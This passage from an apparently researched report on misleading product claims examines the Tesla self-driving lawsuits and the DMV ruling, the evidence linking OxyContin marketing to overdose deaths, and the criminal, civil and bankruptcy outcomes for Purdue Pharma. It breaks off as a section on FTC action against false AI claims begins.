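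### Buyers who may not have seen the same claim

Customers have also sued Tesla over money. Thomas LoSavio paid $8,000 to add driver-assistance features to a Model S a few months after seeing two of Musk's statements, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). One was the website's claim about hardware, and the other was about how far a Tesla could travel with nobody in the driver's seat. LoSavio wanted to sue on behalf of other California buyers in a class action, which lets thousands of people bring one case if the important questions have the same answer for all of them.

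One of those questions is whether a buyer saw a statement. If a company prints a claim on every box, a court can infer that every buyer saw it. But Tesla doesn't pay for traditional advertising, and instead reaches customers through its website, videos, events and Musk's social media account (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*). In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin inferred that buyers across the class had probably been exposed to the hardware statement, but she did not infer this about the other statement.

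In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out Lin's order. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges found too many individual questions about what buyers had seen, and that LoSavio could not show that every class member had been exposed to the hardware statement. They did not decide whether the statement was false, and LoSavio's own case continues. Later that month the drivers asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

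The decision protects Tesla from paying people who never saw the claim. But it also favours companies that spread their claims across web pages, interviews and social media over those that use one label, even if both mislead the same number of people. Few people will sue alone over $8,000, because a lawyer and an expert on driving software could easily cost more.

A product name might avoid the problem, because people who paid for an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability" presumably saw those words when they chose it. The company could still argue that buyers understood the name differently.

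### California's case against two names

In November 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising, citing the two product names and the promise of trips with no action from the driver. The DMV argued that the advertising described the equivalent of an autonomous vehicle and that the cars could not operate as one. It did not need to link a claim to a particular buyer or crash. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge, who decides disputes between the state and the businesses it regulates, concluded that the names were misleading and broke state law.

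The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 it avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

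The cases required very different evidence that a claim had reached or influenced someone:

| Claim or case | Evidence of exposure or influence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Benavides*, misrepresentation | The injured people had themselves relied on the statement | Dismissed |
| *Benavides*, failure to warn | None about the driver's own exposure, because the test was what an ordinary consumer would understand | Went to the jury |
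| Mendoza Martinez | The suit alleged that advertising had misled the driver who died | Settled |
| Buyers' class action | Every class member had been exposed to the same statement | Class rejected, rehearing requested |
| California DMV | The wording was misleading | Tesla changed the wording |

Since January 2023, California law has also barred carmakers and dealers from naming or describing partial driving automation in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car is autonomous. It also requires them to give buyers a notice explaining the system's functions and limits. The naming rule is easier to enforce than a general ban on deception because companies know in advance which kind of name to avoid. The marketing in the DMV's case began in 2021, before this law took effect.

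The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is an improvement because buyers see the correction next to the claim, although "full" and "supervised" still conflict. The DMV says false claims about vehicles "endanger lives", but its announcements contain no evidence that the new wording has changed how anyone drives.

In October 2026, Tesla also dropped its "self-driving" branding in Europe to satisfy regulators, Claims Journal reported.

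## What opioid marketing claimed and what it caused

The lawsuits over Tesla's marketing depend on what one driver or one group of buyers saw. Economists studying the painkiller OxyContin have compared whole states, using death records that cover more than 20 years. OxyContin's active ingredient, oxycodone, is an opioid similar to morphine. Purdue Pharma began selling the drug in the United States in January 1996, as tablets that release oxycodone slowly over 12 hours. Each tablet holds more oxycodone than an ordinary painkiller, and anyone who crushes or dissolves it gets the whole dose at once.

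### What Purdue told doctors

One claim was on the label, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, had approved in 1995. According to the label, the tablets' slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", meaning its appeal to people who want to get high. This was a belief rather than a test result, and FDA officials told Congress's auditors that they had shared it, according to GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2003). They expected abusers to avoid a drug that gave no immediate rush, and did not recognise that people could dissolve the tablets and inject them. But according to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, crushing a tablet was already known at the launch to release 68% of its contents.

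The same label described OxyContin's abuse liability as similar to morphine's and told patients not to crush the tablets. Purdue built its campaign on the label's reassuring sentence, but also promoted the drug as safer than other opioids. GAO noted that the claim of low abuse potential was based on wording the FDA had approved. This partly excuses that claim, but not the exaggeration that OxyContin was safer than other opioids.

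Purdue also told doctors that patients rarely became addicted. In 1998 it distributed 15,000 copies of a video in which a doctor said that opioids cause addiction in less than 1% of patients. A year later it gave its sales representatives 14,000 copies of another video that repeated the figure, to hand out for use in places such as waiting rooms. The FDA told GAO that nobody had substantiated the number. The rules required Purdue to submit the 1998 video for review, but it had not done so. The FDA examined a later version only in October 2002, after GAO asked about it. The agency had 39 staff positions for overseeing all prescription drug advertising, and had received about 34,000 pieces of promotional material in 2001.

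In July 2001 the FDA and Purdue revised the label, removing the sentence about reduced abuse liability and adding the FDA's most serious type of warning. The original label had described addiction as rare when doctors used opioids properly for pain, and the revision added that no data could establish how often patients with chronic pain became addicted.

### Where "less than 1%" came from

Purdue's marketing relied heavily on a letter that Porter and Jick published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1980. According to Becker's BMJ editorial, the five-sentence letter described 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received opioids. The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter* reports four documented addictions, but wrongly implies that all of the nearly 40,000 patients had taken the drugs. Four cases among the roughly 13,000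 patients who had is a rate of about 0.03%.

That figure may be an accurate measure of how often staff documented an addiction in people who took opioids during a hospital stay. But it is almost no evidence of the risk to someone who takes the tablets at home for years because of a bad back. Workado made a similar mistake when it used a result from academic abstracts to advertise its AI detector to people checking marketing copy.

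Scholars repeated the mistake for decades. In 2017 Leung, Juurlink and colleagues traced 608 citations of the letter. The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter* reports that nearly 500 did not mention that the patients were in hospital, and that most used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare. The Washington Times (2017) reported that citations rose considerably after OxyContin was introduced. Scientific American had called the letter an "extensive study".

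Leung and colleagues concluded that this pattern of citation contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. That is plausible, but their count shows only that the medical literature misreported the letter, not whether doctors who read those articles prescribed more opioids. Citations could have risen because of Purdue's campaign, or because of a wider interest in treating pain that also helped Purdue.

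### How the claims reached doctors

Purdue spread its claims mainly through visits to doctors. GAO counted 318 Purdue sales positions for OxyContin in 1996 and 767 in 2002. It also counted at least 300 at Abbott Laboratories, which helped promote the drug. Purdue expected each of its representatives to visit about 35 doctors a week, and they used prescription records to find doctors who already prescribed many opioids. In 2001 the average representative earned a $55,000 salary and a $71,500 bonus that depended on sales.

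The company also paid for more than 5,000 doctors, pharmacists and nurses to attend conferences, usually at resorts. It funded over 20,000 educational programmes on pain. Patients redeemed about 34,000 coupons for a free first supply.

Purdue wanted doctors to prescribe OxyContin for much more than cancer pain, as the opioid "to start with and to stay with". Prescriptions for non-cancer pain rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002, while those for cancer pain rose from 250,000 to just over a million. By 2003, nearly half of the doctors prescribing OxyContin worked in primary care.

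National sales figures can't separate the effect of OxyContin's promotion from a broader change in the treatment of pain. Purdue spent 6 to 12 times as much on promoting OxyContin in its first six years as Janssen had spent on Duragesic, a skin patch containing the opioid fentanyl. Yet from 1997 to 2002, the share of Duragesic prescriptions written for pain other than cancer pain rose from 46% to 72%, while OxyContin's share rose from 73% to 85%. GAO tried to compare OxyContin's availability with the places where people abused it, but found the data on abuse too poor.

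### Comparing states with and without triplicate forms

Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021) found a way round this problem in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*. When OxyContin went on sale, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had "triplicate" programmes. A doctor who prescribed a drug such as oxycodone had to fill in a state form with three copies, for the doctor's records, the pharmacy and the state. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue's market researchers found that few doctors in such states would use OxyContin, and advised the company to market the drug only to doctors elsewhere.

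All five states had adopted their forms years before OxyContin existed, so they weren't responding to the drug. The forms therefore created something close to an experiment, in which most of the country was much more exposed to OxyContin and its marketing than these five states were. In 2000, distributors supplied over 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person in the other states as in these five.

Alpert and colleagues then compared how overdose death rates changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences:

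effect = change in the other states − change in the triplicate states

From 1991–1995 to 1996–2000, the average annual rate in the other states rose from 3.9 to 5.5 deaths per 100,000 people, an increase of about 1.6. In the triplicate states it rose by about 0.3. The difference, 1.3 deaths per 100,000, is the estimated effect of greater exposure to OxyContin. Subtracting the triplicate states' increase removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national campaign to treat pain. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, as they roughly did from 1983 to 1995.

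| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 a year | After adjusting for population size, age, race and education |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 5.2 |

The triplicate states had the higher death rate at first, but the other states overtook them within a few years. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 34% fewer drug overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017, and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths, if they had had triplicate programmes at the launch. These percentages may be somewhat high because they come from the unadjusted version of the analysis, and the adjustments shrink the estimate for the last period by a third.

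The researchers also calculate that OxyContin explains 79% of the national rise in the overdose death rate since 1996. This estimate is much less reliable, because they had to extrapolate to a country with no OxyContin, and even the triplicate states had some.

### Checks on the comparison

Four of the triplicate states are among the largest in the country, so the researchers tested whether the gap reflected something about big states or big cities. The gap remained when they compared those four with the four largest other states, and when they looked only at the most populous urban counties. It also remained after they accounted for unemployment, the loss of manufacturing jobs, competition from Chinese imports and later drug policies.

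Use of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that mostly did not require the form, was almost identical in the two groups. This makes it unlikely that doctors in the triplicate states were simply more cautious about opioids, or had fewer patients in pain. Suicides and deaths from alcohol-related liver disease did not follow the same pattern as overdoses, though they might have if despair had been spreading faster in the other states. The researchers also found no combination of five other states where overdose deaths had grown as slowly in all three periods.

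It is harder to show that less marketing, rather than the forms themselves, kept deaths down. Alpert and colleagues' main evidence comes from Indiana and Michigan, which had abolished their own triplicate programmes in 1994. Overdose deaths in these two states followed almost the same path as in states that had never had the forms. They should have fared better if years of filling in forms had made doctors permanently cautious. The gap between the five triplicate states and the rest also persisted after the last of the forms disappeared in 2004. Purdue kept sending its representatives to the doctors who prescribed most, and most of those were in the other states. From 2013 to 2016, doctors there were still receiving 44% to 71% more in OxyContin promotional payments per resident than doctors in the triplicate states.

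This is stronger evidence against a lasting culture of caution than against an effect of the forms themselves. In 1996 the five states differed from Indiana and Michigan both in having active forms and, apparently, in receiving less marketing. A slow start could also have lasting effects without the influence of sales representatives, because fewer people would have become addicted by 2004 and fewer leftover tablets would have been available to sell. The researchers had no state-by-state figures for Purdue's spending at the launch, so they inferred its pattern from company documents and those later payments.

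Arteaga and Barone (2022), in *A Manufactured Tragedy*, used a design that does not depend on the forms. Purdue first aimed OxyContin at the market for cancer pain, so promotion differed from place to place for reasons that had little to do with drug abuse. They found that this promotion increased the later supply of prescription opioids. In an earlier version, *The Opioid Epidemic* (2021), they estimated that raising an area's supply from the 25th percentile to the 75th increased prescription opioid deaths by 89% and all opioid deaths by 39%. Those percentages measure the effect of supply, and marketing was one cause of that supply. The results could still be wrong if places with more cancer differed in other ways that later led to more overdoses.

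### Payments to doctors and later deaths

Hadland, Rivera-Aguirre and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality*, linked more recent marketing by opioid makers in general to overdose deaths in US counties a year later. They used a federal database of drug companies' payments to doctors for things such as meals, travel and speaking. From August 2013 to the end of 2015, companies made 434,754 payments related to opioids, worth $39.7 million, to 67,507 doctors.

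The researchers found that where the number of payments per resident was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much counties typically vary), the death rate from prescription opioids was 18% higher. A difference of one standard deviation in dollars per resident went with a 9% higher death rate. The average payment was worth about $90, so frequent contact may matter more than the amount paid. Counties with more payments also had higher prescribing rates a year later, which accounted for part of the link between payments and deaths.

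The one-year delay ensures that the marketing came before the deaths, but doesn't show that it caused them. Companies, including Purdue, have sought out doctors who already prescribed heavily. A county with many such doctors could therefore attract payments one year and have more deaths the next, even if the payments didn't change anyone's behaviour.

Another problem is that Hadland and colleagues counted deaths from synthetic opioids, a category that includes illegally made fentanyl as well as the prescribed kind. The Northeast had both the highest marketing spending per resident and the highest death rate, and they did not list region among the factors they adjusted for. Some of the 18% could therefore reflect where illegal fentanyl was spreading.

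Marketing is meant to change what doctors prescribe, so evidence about individual doctors is more direct than evidence about counties. Hadland and colleagues report that an earlier study of doctors who treated patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, found that opioid marketing was associated with more opioid prescribing. The study doesn't infer doctors' behaviour from county averages, but the association can't rule out that doctors who already favour opioids accept more lunches. According to a Massachusetts lawsuit quoted by Alpert and colleagues, the consulting firm McKinsey, which advised Purdue, "confirmed that Purdue's sales visits generated opioid prescriptions".

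### Which objections survive

Purdue did not invent the problem of untreated pain. In 1986 the World Health Organization determined that doctors could relieve cancer pain in most if not all patients, and it encouraged them to prescribe opioids. In 1995 the American Pain Society recommended that doctors check pain as routinely as pulse and blood pressure. But this movement to treat pain was national, so it doesn't explain why deaths rose so much faster in some states than in others. It is also hard to separate from marketing, because Purdue gave money to the Society and helped fund the hospital accreditation body's courses on pain. Still, some patients got relief that they would otherwise have gone without. Alpert and colleagues did not try to measure that benefit, so their estimates cover only the harm.

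Marketing was one cause of the opioid epidemic, though other people and institutions share the responsibility. Purdue's defenders, including one of its lawyers, blame improper prescriptions and illegal drugs. Some doctors were certainly corrupt, and officials in several states told GAO about doctors who had exchanged OxyContin prescriptions for cash or sex. Insurers contributed too. They covered physical and psychological treatments for pain poorly, according to The Medicine Maker's *the human cost of greed*, which made a prescription the easier choice. Powell, Pacula and Taylor (2020), whom Alpert and colleagues cite, found that better access to opioids through Medicare led to more diversion and more overdose deaths. If promotion put more tablets within reach of a corrupt doctor, the resulting deaths have at least two causes, and the state comparison includes those deaths.

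The evidence also supports economic decline as a contributing cause. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) compared manufacturing counties that lost a car assembly plant with others whose plants stayed open, and found that opioid overdose deaths among working-age adults rose more where a plant had closed. But the gap between triplicate and other states hardly changed when Alpert and colleagues accounted for economic shocks. Losing a job may make someone more likely to misuse a drug, and promotion affects whether that person has a strong one at home.

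Purdue did not sell heroin or illegal fentanyl, so its role in the later deaths from those drugs is harder to establish. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to abuse, and many people who had misused the old tablets switched to heroin. In earlier studies, members of the same team found that heroin deaths then grew faster in states where more people had misused OxyContin. Fentanyl later entered the heroin supply. In the triplicate comparison, the gap in heroin deaths after 2010 was not statistically significant, but a sharp gap in deaths from synthetic opioids appeared in 2014.

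The original marketing can therefore be a cause of a fentanyl death in 2017, but only through a long chain of events that includes the new tablets and the drug dealers. The estimate for 1996–2010, when prescription drugs drove the difference between the states, is better evidence of the effect of OxyContin itself.

The strongest remaining objection is that marketing a drug is different from making it available. The state comparison provides strong evidence that OxyContin's arrival, together with Purdue's efforts to sell it, caused many deaths, and reasonably good evidence that promotion was an important part of that. None of these studies separates the effect of the false statements from that of the visits, dinners and coupons that came with them, and none measured whether doctors who heard "less than 1%" believed it. A truthful campaign of the same size might also have sold a great deal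 of OxyContin.

The closest thing to a test of whether these claims affected sales came after July 2001, when the label changed and Purdue stopped distributing the videos. OxyContin prescriptions had grown by 69% in 2000 and 21% in 2001, but grew by less than 1% in 2002, although Purdue's sales force stayed the same size. We would expect this if the reassuring claims had been important to sales. But news reports of overdoses were also spreading, the coupons had ended, and police had begun arresting doctors.

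## How opioid marketing was punished

Purdue paid no fine when it revised OxyContin's label in July 2001. The FDA's tools at that point were the rules for prescription drugs, which are stricter than the FTC's rules for other products. The FDA must approve a drug's label, and the company's promotion must be consistent with it. Advertisements must also show a "fair balance" between benefits and risks. The federal regulation *Prescription-drug advertisements* prohibits companies from describing a drug's effectiveness at length without a comparable account of its side effects and of the patients who should not take it. It also prohibits leaving out important facts about the consequences of using the drug.

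The new label narrowed the approved use from moderate to severe pain lasting "more than a few days" to pain requiring round-the-clock relief over an extended period, according to an FDA timeline. In a letter to doctors, *Important Drug Warning* (2001), Purdue Pharma attributed the change to reports of illegal misuse and did not mention its own promotion as a cause.

A little over a year later, Purdue ran two advertisements in the Journal of the American Medical Association. One showed a man fishing with a boy under the headline "There can be life with relief". The label's boxed warning about abuse and fatal overdose appeared only in the accompanying summary of prescribing information. The FDA objected in its *Warning Letter* of January 17, 2003 that doctors expect to find the most serious risks in the body of an advertisement, and that true information elsewhere does not correct a misleading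 impression. The FTC treats fine print in much the same way, though the readers of these advertisements were doctors.

The letter came 107 days after the first advertisement and carried no fine. A company spokesman told The Washington Times (2003) that Purdue withdrew the advertisements and ran new versions that the FDA had cleared. Purdue had also halted an advertisement after an FDA letter in May 2000, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *OxyContin Marketing Tactics Under Attack*. Letters like these can stop a printed advertisement with fairly little effort, but they are much less useful against what a sales representative tells a doctor in private.

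### The 2007 conviction and the documents behind it

Those private conversations were central to the criminal case. A drug is "misbranded" if its labelling is false or misleading, and labelling includes the brochures and article reprints that representatives hand to doctors. Selling a misbranded drug with intent to defraud or mislead is a felony.

In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to that felony. In the *Agreed Statement of Facts* filed with the plea, the company admitted that from December 1995 to June 2001 some supervisors and employees had marketed OxyContin as carrying a lower risk of addiction, abuse and withdrawal than other painkillers. No clinical studies supported this claim. Before the FDA approved the drug, one of its reviewers had written that "I would not allow a 'better' claim".

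Internal documents provided evidence that Purdue's misleading claims were intentional rather than scientific errors. Before the launch, Purdue wanted to say that its tablets produced "fewer peaks and valleys" in the blood than ordinary oxycodone. The FDA suggested showing the blood levels for both, but Purdue deleted the claim instead. In December 1998, a pharmacist hired by Purdue repeated the claim while training all the company's district sales managers, using a graph that did not show the actual clinical data. Some sales representatives later showed similar graphs to doctors.

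The documents about withdrawal are more damaging. Purdue employees helped write a journal article, published in March 2000, on a study of 106 arthritis patients. The article suggested that people on low doses could stop abruptly without withdrawal. A British affiliate had already told Purdue that eight patients had symptoms possibly related to withdrawal, and in February 2001 a new review listed eleven. When an employee asked whether to write up the finding or whether it would "add to the current negative press", a supervisor advised against writing it up. Between that review and the end of June, Purdue gave some of its representatives another 10,615 copies of the article.

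Purdue and three executives paid $634.5 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007). The company paid $600 million of this, of which only $500,000 was a criminal fine, the legal maximum. It forfeited $276.1 million, the largest item. Government health programmes received $160 million, and $130 million was for private claims.

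Purdue's penalty was about 21% of the roughly $2.8 billion that OxyContin brought in during the period of the false claims. Whether that cancelled the gain from the claims depends on how many sales they produced, which nobody has measured. If they produced a fifth of the revenue, or $560 million, Purdue paid back slightly more than all of it, but if they produced half, it paid back 43%. A company that thought it had a good chance of escaping detection would also have given the penalty less weight when deciding whether to make the claims.

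The three executives, who paid $34.5 million of the total, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours under a law that holds responsible corporate officers liable for misbranding even if they did not know about it. In an *Opinion and Order* of July 2007, Chief Judge James Jones called the question of prison close but decided against it because the government had offered no proof that they knew of the misbranding. In 2018 the New York Times reported that prosecutors had recommended felony charges against the executives in a confidential memo, and that senior Justice Department officials had not supported the recommendation.

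In the same week as the plea, Purdue agreed to pay a much smaller sum, $19.5 million, to 26 states and the District of Columbia, according to JURIST's *OxyContin maker pleads guilty to misleading public on drug addictiveness* (2007). That averages about $720,000 each. The accompanying consumer protection judgments barred deceptive claims about OxyContin and required Purdue to watch for signs that people were abusing the tablets or diverting them to the black market.

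### Why injured patients kept losing

Insurers and an addicted patient asked Jones to order restitution. Purdue replied that each insurer would have to prove that a representative had misled a particular doctor, that the doctor had relied on the false statement when prescribing, and that the insurer had paid more than it would have for another painkiller. A patient who deceived the doctor, or a doctor who prescribed carelessly, could also break the causal link between the false statement and the loss. Jones agreed that resolving these questions would take months or years, and refused to order restitution.

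Patients who sued separately had the same difficulty. In one Texas case, the doctor testified that a better warning would not have changed the prescription, and the patient's side lost. Doctors have a motive to say this, because otherwise they would have to admit that a salesperson fooled them. But a court can hardly assume that the doctor is wrong without other evidence. Courts also generally refused class actions, because patients had received and used the drug for different reasons.

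State and local governments found a way around this by suing for public nuisance. This old legal claim covers conduct, such as blocking a road or polluting a river, that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public. A court can order the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to clean it up, instead of compensating each injured person. Governments argued that the opioid companies had interfered with public health and should pay for treatment and prevention. They did not have to find a doctor who had believed a particular sales representative, or defend a patient who had crushed the tablets. They could also use evidence about whole populations, such as the comparison of states with and without triplicate forms, which would do little to help a single patient's lawsuit.

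Oklahoma won the first such trial. In August 2019 a judge found that Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing had helped cause the state's opioid crisis and ordered the company to pay $572 million for one year of work to abate it. The judge later cut the sum to $465 million to correct an arithmetic error. In November 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out the award. It held that nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product, partly because a company doesn't control the product after selling it and could face endless liability.

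The argument about control is convincing for tablets that somebody resells, but weak for false statements, which a company controls completely. The state supreme court did not find that Johnson & Johnson's marketing was truthful, but Oklahoma had dropped its other claims before trial, including those under its consumer protection law, so no other claim could support the award.

Later appeals rulings have differed, so the strength of a nuisance claim over opioids now depends heavily on where the plaintiff sues. In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute bars such claims, which undercut a $650 million judgment that two counties had won against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart. In October 2025 a federal appeals court revived a nuisance case that Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia, had brought against three drug distributors.

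State consumer protection law avoids some of these problems because it targets the deception itself, but a drug's FDA approval can block a state's claims. In 2019 a North Dakota judge dismissed the state's case against Purdue, partly on the ground that federal law overrode the state's claims about marketing that was consistent with the FDA-approved label.

### Kickbacks and Purdue's second conviction

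The false claims in the 2007 case stopped six years before the conviction, so the penalties did not end them. Purdue's next crimes began the year of the conviction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, from 2007 to 2017 Purdue marketed opioids to hundreds of prescribers it had good reason to suspect of writing prescriptions with no legitimate medical purpose. It misled the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) about its programme for preventing diversion, and used those prescriptions to justify requests to manufacture more opioids. It also paid doctors through a speaker programme to prescribe more of its drugs.

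Purdue pleaded guilty to three felonies in November 2020, none of them for telling doctors that OxyContin was less addictive than rival drugs. The 2007 penalties may have deterred Purdue from repeating that claim, or the claim may have become too hard to believe. Either way, the company kept seeking sales from doctors it should have avoided.

Two of the felonies were conspiracies to violate the Anti-Kickback Statute, which prohibits payments meant to influence care that federal health programmes pay for. Prosecutors do not have to prove a false statement under this law, so it was well suited to Purdue's deal with Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that supplied doctors with software for patient records.

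Practice Fusion asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. The announcement did not name the company, but the American Bankruptcy Institute identifies it as Purdue. In its deals with drug companies, Practice Fusion let them help choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the conditions that triggered it and sometimes draft the wording. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. A doctor would have seen what looked like neutral advice while choosing a treatment, and would have had no reason to discount it as advertising.

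In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. About $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture for the opioid deal. The rest settled civil allegations, including some about thirteen other sponsored alerts and false statements about what the software could do. The company also had to publish documents about its conduct and get an independent body's approval for any future sponsored alert. The fine alone was about 25 times what the company had received for the opioid alert, a much higher ratio than Purdue faced in 2007.

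Kickback evidence also helped send John Kapoor, the founder of Insys Therapeutics, to prison. He received five and a half years in 2020 for a racketeering conspiracy that included bribing doctors to prescribe a fentanyl spray. Prosecutors had to prove what Kapoor personally knew and agreed to, which those in the 2007 case against Purdue's executives had not attempted.

### The national settlements

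By 2021 thousands of local governments had sued. That July, Johnson & Johnson and the three largest drug distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion, $5 billion of it from Johnson & Johnson. The drug makers Teva and Allergan later settled, as did CVS, Walgreens and Walmart. The total is more than $50 billion, according to the Associated Press report *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026).

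Much of this total was not for deceptive marketing. The distributors agreed to pay about $21 billion and the three pharmacy chains nearly $14 billion, mainly over allegations that they had supplied opioids despite signs of diversion. Most of the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the amounts reflect the risk of losing at trial as well as the evidence of harm.

The consulting firm McKinsey also had to pay for the marketing advice it gave Purdue, which shows that a firm can be liable for promotion even if it doesn't market or sell the drug itself. In 2021 it agreed to pay $573 million to 47 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. In December 2024 it agreed to pay another $650 million to resolve federal criminal and civil investigations into its work to "turbocharge" OxyContin sales. A former senior partner pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by destroying records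 and received six months in prison.

### Purdue's bankruptcy

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Its owners, members of the Sackler family, later offered up to $6 billion in exchange for protection from civil lawsuits over opioids, including suits by people who had not agreed to give them up. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that bankruptcy law does not let a court cancel claims against the Sacklers without the claimants' consent, because the Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy themselves.

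The family's replacement offer was larger, although opponents of the ruling had feared that victims would get nothing. The family agreed to contribute $6.5 billion to $7 billion over 15 years. Creditors could accept a smaller payment and keep their right to sue the Sacklers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. The court confirmed the plan on November 18, 2025, and it took effect on May 1, 2026, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of (I) Occurrence of Effective Date* (2026). Claimants who did not release the family can now sue its members.

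The $7.4 billion usually cited for the settlement includes about $900 million from Purdue. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *$7.4 Billion Settlement With Purdue Pharma And Sackler Family Goes Into Effect* (2026) gives a schedule under which the Sacklers pay $1.5 billion at once and another $1.4 billion by May 2029. If the rest arrives in equal annual payments until 2041, and money a year from now is worth 5% less than money today, the whole settlement is worth about $6 billion today. The Sacklers received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018, although they said nearly half went to taxes for the business.

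The criminal sentence was a precondition for the plan. On April 28, 2026, Judge Madeline Cox Arleo imposed a $3.544 billion fine and a $2 billion forfeiture on Purdue. With a $2.8 billion civil claim, the federal total was about $8.3 billion, but the government agreed to collect only $225 million, less than 3% of it. This was reasonable, since Purdue could not have paid both the federal government and its other creditors in full. Even so, the $8.3 billion total is a poor measure of what the crime cost the company. Arleo said at the hearing that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence".

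Purdue no longer exists. Its manufacturing passed to Knoa Pharma, a new company that is not allowed to market opioids and operates under an independent monitor. Knoa Pharma appointed Michael Goettler as chief executive in July (Knoa Pharma, 2026). The settlement also bars the Sacklers from selling opioids in the United States and requires more than 30 million documents to be published. The documents may be among the settlement's most useful results, because they could show which claims Purdue's staff thought were working.

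### Where the money has gone

Almost none of the 2007 money went to people with addictions. The agreement gave $20 million to Virginia's prescription monitoring programme but nothing to treatment. Jones regretted this, and prosecutors explained that they did not want to direct treatment funds because doing so was outside their expertise. By contrast, the 2021 settlement with Johnson & Johnson and the distributors requires governments to spend at least 85% of the money on dealing with the opioid crisis.

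That category is broad. In 2025 New Jersey's comptroller criticised the township of Irvington for spending more than $600,000 on two concerts, which the township defended as opioid awareness events. The fact that a programme fits the category also doesn't prove that it saves lives.

Purdue's settlement is the only major one that pays some individual victims, according to Mulvihill. These victims will share up to $865 million, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, and individual payments are expected to range from about $8,000 to $16,000. Lawyers and other professionals in the case have cost more than $1 billion. NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor* reports that about 40% of individual claims had failed by the time the plan took effect. One mother told Arleo that she expected nothing because she could not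 find medical records from 23 years earlier. The delay again favoured the company, because evidence that victims needed had disappeared.

### Thirty years from claim to settlement

The table measures each delay from December 1995, when the false claims covered by the 2007 plea began. The death counts come from federal death records and include deaths from heroin and illegal fentanyl.

| Event | Date | Time since first claims | US opioid overdose deaths that year |
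|---|---|---|---|
| FDA letter about an OxyContin advertisement | May 2000 | 4 years 5 months | 8,400 |
| Boxed warning added to label | July 2001 | 5 years 7 months | 9,500 |
| FDA warning letter | January 2003 | 7 years 1 month | 12,900 |
| First guilty plea | May 2007 | 11 years 5 months | 18,500 |
| Second guilty plea | November 2020 | 24 years 11 months | 68,600 |
| Johnson & Johnson and distributors' settlement | July 2021 | 25 years 7 months | 80,400 |
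| Purdue settlement takes effect | May 2026 | 30 years 5 months | Not yet available |

Annual deaths nearly doubled between the boxed warning and the first conviction. A prosecution in 2001 might not have prevented the increase, because many people were already addicted and other companies were selling opioids too, but a penalty then could still have affected how doctors prescribed to new patients. By 2021 illegal fentanyl was involved in most opioid deaths, and orders about marketing prescription painkillers could do little to reduce its supply.

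## US federal action against false AI claims

Federal action over AI claims is much more recent than the opioid cases. Most of it dates from September 25, 2024, when the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. The agency was checking whether products use AI as advertised and "whether they work as marketers say they will", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024). Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

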